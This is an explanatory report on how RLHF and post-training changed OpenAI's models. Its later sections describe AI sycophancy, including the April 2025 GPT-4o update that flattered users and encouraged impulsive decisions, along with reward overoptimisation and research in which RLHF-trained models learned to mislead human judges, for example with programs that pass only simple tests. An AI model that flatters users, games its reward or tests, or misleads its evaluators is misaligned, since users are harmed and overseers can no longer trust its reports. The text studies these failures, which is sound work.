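OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents a system that chooses when to answer quickly and when to reason for longer. OpenAI also introduced safe completions for GPT-5. Earlier training largely divided requests into those to answer and those to refuse, which works badly when the same question could come from someone planning a fireworks display or someone planning an attack. Safe completions focus on the answer instead of the request. Training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, and penalises serious violations more than slight ones. For example, the model might explain the general principles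 but leave out exact quantities. It no longer has to guess the user's intention correctly, but it does have to judge which details would be dangerous.

#### How closely models follow the rules in 2026

The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models do not yet follow it fully. OpenAI usually writes the rules for models up to three months ahead, so current models may not have been trained to follow them yet. Training can also teach behaviour that contradicts the rules, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in a new setting.

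In March 2026, OpenAI published test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Its newer models follow the document more often than its older ones. The company attributes most of the improvement to better training, and a small part to judging the older models by rules written after their release.

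## Checking what the ratings changed

To find out how human ratings changed a model, researchers need to compare it with one that differs only in post-training. GPT-3 and ChatGPT had different base models, so they don't meet this condition. OpenAI has published two comparisons of models that share a base, one between GPT-3 and InstructGPT and the other between GPT-4's base model and the finished GPT-4.

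Even these comparisons measure post-training as a whole. InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before it learned from rankings. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3 trained only on the demonstrations (the SFT model), which helps separate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI published no results for a comparable intermediate version of GPT-4.

### What labellers preferred

For the main test, labellers judged answers to prompts from customers whose requests OpenAI had not used in training. They ranked InstructGPT highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt and plain GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73 per cent of the time, few-shot GPT-3 71 per cent and plain GPT-3 85 per cent.

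The comparison with few-shot GPT-3 depends on how good GPT-3's prompt was. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward model score. A longer search might have narrowed the gap. The test prompts also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an early version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

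Not all instruction fine-tuning produced this improvement. The versions of GPT-3 trained on the public collections FLAN and T0 were rated only about as high as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, and raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to theirs 78 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively.

### Truthfulness and invented facts

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. The first used customers' closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied article, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers found invented information in 41 per cent of GPT-3's answers and 21 per cent of InstructGPT's.

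The SFT model may have made things up less often than either GPT-3 or InstructGPT. A personal website has a copy of the results table from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which gives rates of 41 per cent for GPT-3, 8 per cent for the SFT model and 17 per cent for InstructGPT. (The InstructGPT figure differs from the paper's, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the models it sold.) If the copy is accurate, the demonstrations caused the whole improvement, and reinforcement learning then undid part of it. The setback may be due to labellers preferring fuller answers, which have more room for invention.

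The second measure was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions include "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" A model can avoid falsehoods by never answering, so the test also counts how many answers are both true and informative. The table gives that percentage for the 175-billion-parameter models. Other models, trained for the purpose, classified the answers.

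| Text before the question | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| An instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 22.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". They do not explain the difference, though each description fits part of the data. The largest model's score rose by a factor of 2.7 with one prompt and only 1.3 with another. When people judged the answers, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Doubling a score that starts below 25 per cent can also be a modest gain in absolute terms.

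The SFT model shows why informativeness matters. With both texts in the prompt, 85 per cent of its answers were true, but only 21 per cent were true and informative, because it had mostly learned to decline. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to be truthful while still answering, at least with the first two prompts.

The test was also somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because the test's makers had chosen some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. InstructGPT still did better on the remaining questions, and its lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

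InstructGPT remained easy to mislead with a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, but added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

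### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with an automated program that gives more toxic text a higher score. Without further instructions, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT averaged 0.234 and GPT-3 0.231. When the prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.196, while GPT-3's barely changed, at 0.233. The researchers reported that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when given this instruction.

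When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400 and GPT-3's only to 0.285. Training had made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, whether the request was for polite or offensive language. This is to be expected, because the labellers had put helpfulness first.

The tests for bias used pairs of sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". Ouyang and colleagues computed the probability that the model gave to each sentence, rescaled the two to add up to one, and calculated the entropy in bits:

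$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model with no preference gives each sentence a probability of 50 per cent, for an entropy of 1. A split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.74. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 on this test, Winogender, and InstructGPT averaged 0.737, so the training made almost no difference. With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's entropy fell to 0.696, which counts as more bias.

Entropy is a crude measure of bias because a model that always assumed mechanics were women would score as badly as one that always assumed they were men. Ouyang and colleagues say the pattern of the bias is unclear and the instructed models seem more certain of their choices.

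### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other tasks, a loss called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues looked for this on public tests, including SQuADv2, where the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP, where it also has to count or compare. In one DROP example, a passage gives the share of a city's population in each age group, and the model has to name the second-largest group.

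The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt. Higher is better on all four tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone made the model worse on all of these tests. InstructGPT, which OpenAI also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, recovered most of the loss and did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Adding the text took more computation, but labellers liked the answers about as much with it as without it.

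The tax was larger without solved examples. In that setting, InstructGPT scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 64.3, and 15.2 on DROP against 27.5. Part of this gap may come from how the answers are worded, because the F1 score used for both tests measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the correct answer "It was 25 to 44" scores only 0.75, because two of its five words are extra. Solved examples show the model how short its answers should be, which would help explain why they nearly close the gap on DROP. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because RLHF alone caused large losses even with solved examples.

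The alignment tax also grew with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the usual number of answers, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4's base model and on the finished model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the finished model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

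The finished model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and some scores changed a good deal. On AP Microeconomics, an American school exam, its score fell from 90.0 to 76.7 per cent, and on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest, it rose from 20 to 32 per cent. These exams are short, so the changes amount to four questions out of 30 and three out of 25. On the longest exam, a set of 1,080 medical questions, the score fell from 77.9 to 74.7 per cent.

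OpenAI deliberately made the comparison easy for the base model. It put solved questions with explanations in the prompt to show the model what kind of text to produce. It also left out essays and other free-response questions, where the finished model would have had an advantage because it could follow instructions. The equal averages therefore show that RLHF neither added nor removed much exam knowledge. A student who typed in a question without any solved examples would still have found the finished model far more useful.

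Truthfulness did improve. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the finished model was much better. For example, when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it answered that you can, despite the proverb. It still missed a question about a guitarist named Elvis whose father was an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data included TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement could come from training on those questions.

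#### Why the preference over GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence

Labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70.2 per cent of the time, but this does not measure the effect of RLHF, because both models had gone through it and their base models differed. GPT-4's base model alone scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5, and solved 67.0 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 48.1. A model that knows more and reasons better will usually write better answers even if its post-training is the same.

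OpenAI ran the preference test carefully. It took prompts from real users, generated one answer from each model, put the two in random order and asked labellers which one the user would have wanted. It removed very short prompts. It also removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so GPT-4's better handling of harmful requests can't have affected the result much.

The same problem affects OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy, where GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

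### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is correct about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU by grouping answer choices by the probability GPT-4 gave them and calculating how often the choices in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

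OpenAI does not explain the loss, but the two training objectives may explain it. Suppose a model can narrow a question down to two answers, and the first is right for 70 per cent of similar questions. Pretraining pushes the model towards giving the first answer a 70 per cent probability, because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text.

Suppose that, in reinforcement learning, the model picks the first answer with probability $p$ and gets one point if its choice is right. Its average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3+0.4p$. This rises from 0.58 at $p=0.7$ to 0.69 at $p=0.97$ and is highest when the model always picks the first answer. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards certainty, and only the KL penalty works against this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes the same tendency of probability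 to shift towards answers that were already likely.

The loss matters most to developers who use token probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. These probabilities are separate from the confidence a model expresses in its text. GPT-4 can write "I'm not sure" before a token to which it assigns a probability near 100%, or "I'm sure" before one to which it assigns a low probability.

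### OpenAI's explanation of invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a model will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. Many facts, such as the birthday of an obscure person, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in its training text. If a fifth of such facts appear there exactly once, they predict that a base model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

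Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts survive post-training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess.

They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$, the deduction should be $t/(1-t)$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent certain then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 per cent certain loses 0.6.

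OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

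The argument is mostly mathematical, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much it would help. Their explanation also concerns tests with known answers, whereas InstructGPT's reward came from people's preferences, which could either discourage or encourage made-up answers. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility, but a labeller who does not know the answer may still prefer a confident made-up answer to an honest refusal.

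### Whether post-training adds abilities

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the InstructGPT models, suggests that post-training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argues that post-training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2 per cent as much computation and data as pretraining.

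GPT-4's nearly unchanged exam average supports this, and so does an example from Ouyang and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what a list does in a short piece of code. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT wrote an explanation. On repeated attempts, however, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. Training had made an answer more likely but not noticeably better, since InstructGPT's explanation was not quite correct.

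Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a hypothesis in *LIMA*, proposing that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43 per cent of test prompts, a high share for so little fine-tuning, but preferred GPT-4's answers for the other 57 per cent.

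Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and did no fine-tuning. They took answers written by post-trained models and checked, token by token, what the corresponding base models would have chosen. The two agreed at most positions, and the differences were mainly in style, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. A prompt with a few well-written sample answers was enough to make strong base models behave much like assistants.

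This comparison probably understates the effect of post-training. At each position, the base model was given the finished model's answer up to that point. If the answer begins with "Here is a story about a frog", even a base model will go on to tell the story. The few tokens on which the models disagree can therefore determine the rest of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues' results also show that prompting has limits, since raters usually preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

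Other evidence counts against the hypothesis more directly. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored 61 per cent and InstructGPT 77 per cent, although both had 15 solved examples in the prompt. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and found that scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming kept rising. If the training taught only style, a few hundred examples should have been enough. They also found that people's preferences were a poor guide to how well a model reasoned, which weakens the evidence from *LIMA*.

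#### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The dispute has since moved to models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. These models solve far more mathematics problems on the first attempt than their base models do, but a base model may reach the same solutions if it has enough attempts. Suppose it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is

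$$1-0.98^{256}\approx 99.4\%$$

If training raises the success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes much more reliable, but it still solves only problems that its base model could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models did better when each had many. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reports the opposite for a small model trained for much longer on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts the base model had.

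OpenAI's description fits InstructGPT fairly well, and the exam results suggest that it fits GPT-4 too. It is a poor general rule because the argument for it depended on post-training using little computation. Developers now use much more, so the limit may no longer apply to their models. The answer also depends on what counts as having an ability, since a correct solution that appears once in a million attempts is of no use to someone who cannot recognise it.

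### Variety

Making good answers more likely makes other answers less likely. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions that ChatGPT tends to repeat the same few jokes when asked for one several times. The formula for the ideal policy in RLHF predicts something like this, because when the KL penalty is weak, a joke with a slightly higher reward can take most of the probability.

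*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models that had also gone through RLHF, on summarising and following instructions. RLHF helped the models handle inputs unlike those in training, and the benefit grew as the inputs became more different. It also made their outputs much less varied. A developer who wants a reliable assistant may accept this loss of variety more readily than someone who wants twenty ideas for a novel.

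*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of variety: how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, and how much its finished answers differ. A model can have the first without the second, for example by spreading its probability over many wordings of the same joke. The paper reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

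The loss also looks different if only good answers count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures the variety in meaning among outputs that reach a certain quality. By this measure, models trained on preferences did better than base models and SFT models, although their wording and sentence structure varied less. In an invented example, a base model might write 100 different programs, of which 10 work, each using a different method, while a trained model writes 70 that work but use only 20 methods between them. The trained model repeats itself more but gives the user twice as many useful methods. The improvement comes from the larger number of good answers, which are no more varied among themselves than before.

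Researchers have tried to recover variety by changing the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual one for quality. It also surveys earlier attempts, including replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance, which increased variety but made the models somewhat worse at following people's preferences. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines the same loss of variety in models whose rewards come from checkable answers, so the problem is not specific to human ratings.

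### Expressed opinions

Training on human ratings can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The answers from OpenAI's base models were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Its models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. These models also put nearly all their probability on a single option. For example, text-davinci-003 almost always approved of President Biden, although the public was divided.

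One might expect the shift towards well-educated people, since many of InstructGPT's labellers had degrees. But text-davinci-003 and the original GPT-3 have different base models, so ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the change in opinions.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, removed this uncertainty by training models themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represented opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and also tested RLHF on one model and DPO, which learns from comparisons without a reward model, on another.

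The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The change carried over to subjects that the researchers had left out of training, such as work and family. It also carried over to answers in the models' own words, although all the training had used multiple-choice questions.

Further training also made the models worse at taking the other side when told to. A model trained towards collectivism increasingly gave the collectivist answer even when the prompt told it to put personal choice first regardless of what it would normally recommend. To find out whether the model was refusing the request or could no longer tell which answer fitted it, Dierking and colleagues showed it both answers and asked which one expressed individualism. The model got this wrong on most of the questions where it had failed to follow the instruction, so refusal explained only a small part of the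 decline.

After some fine-tuning on recognising which answer expressed which view, the models could again follow most such instructions, while their default opinions stayed largely the same. A developer could therefore give a model a default view and still leave it able to express others. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on one side of each question, so the experiment shows what such training can do but does not show how far it has gone in any commercial system.

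Real ratings are rarely so one-sided, but a small majority can have a large effect. Suppose 55 per cent of labellers prefer one of two opinions, and the starting model expresses each half the time. A reward model that fits these ratings scores the majority's opinion higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2/0.02}$, about 22,000, and expresses the minority's opinion less than once in 20,000 answers. Actual training stops well short of this ideal but moves in the same direction.

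Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer specify how often each opinion should appear in answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the model's answers close to that mix. Another language model classifies which opinion each answer expresses. In their experiments, this method raised the reward on one cultural scale and brought opinions closer to the chosen mix on another. The developer still has to decide which questions should get a mix of opinions and in what proportions.

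## When the model learns to please raters

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of. People sometimes approve of answers that are false, padded or flattering, and training then makes such answers more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe two gaps that can cause this. The automatic reward can differ from a person's rating, and the person's rating can differ from the truth. The first gap is easier to find because anyone who reads the answers can see that they are bad. People checking for the second gap can make the same mistakes as the raters.

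### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where people's approval stops rising. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimised summaries against an early version of their reward model and had people judge the results. The summaries improved at first, then got worse with more optimisation. Eventually, summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to get lower approval from people.

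Measuring this precisely would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and used the 6-billion-parameter model to check how good the answers really were.

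They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy's parameters. Both methods move the answers away from what the starting model would usually write. For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

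$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The $\alpha$ term describes the early gains, and the $\beta$ term describes how strongly the curve later bends downwards. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse.

#### Where true quality peaks

The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the true score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The true score is measured in standard deviations of the large reward model's scores. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 (invented values), the peak is at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers.

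| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

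For PPO, the true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the peak is at $d\approx2.7$, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a true score of 1.36. If training continues to a KL divergence of about 55, the true score falls back to zero, and the policy is no better than when it started.

A developer who trains on real ratings cannot draw this curve, because nobody has the true score for every answer. The reward model's own score cannot replace it, because in these experiments that score kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, after the true score had begun to fall. The warning sign is that the reward keeps rising while people giving new ratings stop preferring the newer version.

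#### Why it falls

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the problem. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1.6 points above average in true quality, because true quality accounts for $1/(1+0.25)$, or 80 per cent, of the lead. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

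Gao and colleagues think that quality falls mainly because the policy moves towards answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even when the extra length no longer helps.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and which had a true score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 although the true score was −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, whose true score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's. The "true" scores come from the large reward model, which is only a stand-in for people, and the experiment doesn't measure errors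 that the model shares with them.

#### More ratings and fresher ones

Training the reward models on more comparisons made them harder to exploit, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, they did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

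Collecting new ratings during training should help more, because the new reward model learns from the kind of answers the policy now writes. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the PPO formula predicts an extra true score of $\beta d\ln k$. In the example above, two rounds instead of one would add 0.94 to the peak score of 1.36. This calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test, and it must fail for very large $k$. ChatGPT's trainers rated new versions of the model several times, but OpenAI has not published how much each round improved the model.

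Collecting more ratings brings rapidly shrinking returns, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The paper treats choosing an answer as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, the highest achievable true reward grows only with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the best possible gain by about 41 per cent. The safe KL divergence from the original model grows with $\ln M$, so a developer with few ratings should stop training early.

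Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest model, the rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward, a curve based on $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57 per cent. The first two fit almost equally well there, but the square root did clearly better with larger models. They picked or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the effect of more ratings on a full RLHF run remains untested.

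The same problem occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. The formula for PPO fitted these methods too, and the trained models' answers also got worse once the policy had moved too far from its starting point.

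### Long answers and hedging

Length is the easiest feature for a reward model to learn. Raters often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model can learn to score the length instead of the information. A policy trained against it then raises its score by repeating itself. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's wordiness came partly from raters' preference for longer answers. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

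Outside OpenAI, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model using a reward learned from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. According to Wen and colleagues, the model wrote longer answers of lower quality. Hou and colleagues found that answers grew longer during reinforcement learning with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and much more so with GRPO.

Comparing answers of similar length can reveal this bias. If people then no longer prefer the new model, the training has mostly taught it to write more. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for length during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that such a correction changed how much the models improved at a given KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Once longer answers no longer raise the reward, a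 model can exploit some other feature that is rewarded too highly. A penalty also discourages answers that need to be long, such as a full legal contract.

Hedging can arise in a similar way. If labellers reward humility, as OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to do, the reward model may learn to favour hedged answers in general. Easy questions, like the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, are a good test for this because a well-informed person would answer them without hedging. Instructions to reward doubt only where it is justified would be better, but labellers can follow them only if they know how certain the answer is, and few would know that for a difficult medical question.

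### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose someone shares a business plan, says they have already quit their job to pursue it, and asks for an opinion. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that the costs exceed the income. The person may well rate the praise more highly. If enough users do the same, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

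Researchers can test for this by asking the same question several times and changing only the user's stated opinion. A model that calls a poem strong when the user claims to love it, and weak when the user claims to dislike it, is responding to the user instead of the poem. Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy in models trained to be helpful, and Wen and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such training increases sycophancy and that people approve of flawed answers that are sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could fool people, but they had told the model to deceive. The test therefore shows that raters can be fooled, but not how often ordinary training leads a model to fool them.

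#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

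OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the update. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

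Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how such changes can still combine to favour flattery. The main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 points and a flattering one 0.4, and three changes each add 0.25 points to the flattering answer. It scores 0.65 with one change and 0.9 with two, so training still favours the honest answer. With all three it scores 1.15, so training favours the flattering one.

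OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the model in that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the reward, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

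By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's system message to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily in feedback. OpenAI made these commitments in the week of the failure, and neither account gives figures for how sycophantic the model had been or how well the measures worked. Measuring long-term satisfaction may also miss sycophancy, because a user who never learns that the business plan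 was bad may stay content with the praise.

### Errors that raters miss

A bystander can often recognise a flattering answer. Wen and colleagues studied a harder case, in which careful people try to find out whether an answer is correct and fail. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF makes such failures more common.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers recruited 35 judges through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One came from ratings of arguments about such stories, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers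 of two chatbots.

In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs for difficult programming problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, judges had written two or three simple tests per program. To imitate this, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests, 34 on average.

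RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how the judges' ratings changed. The last column shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
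| Story, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
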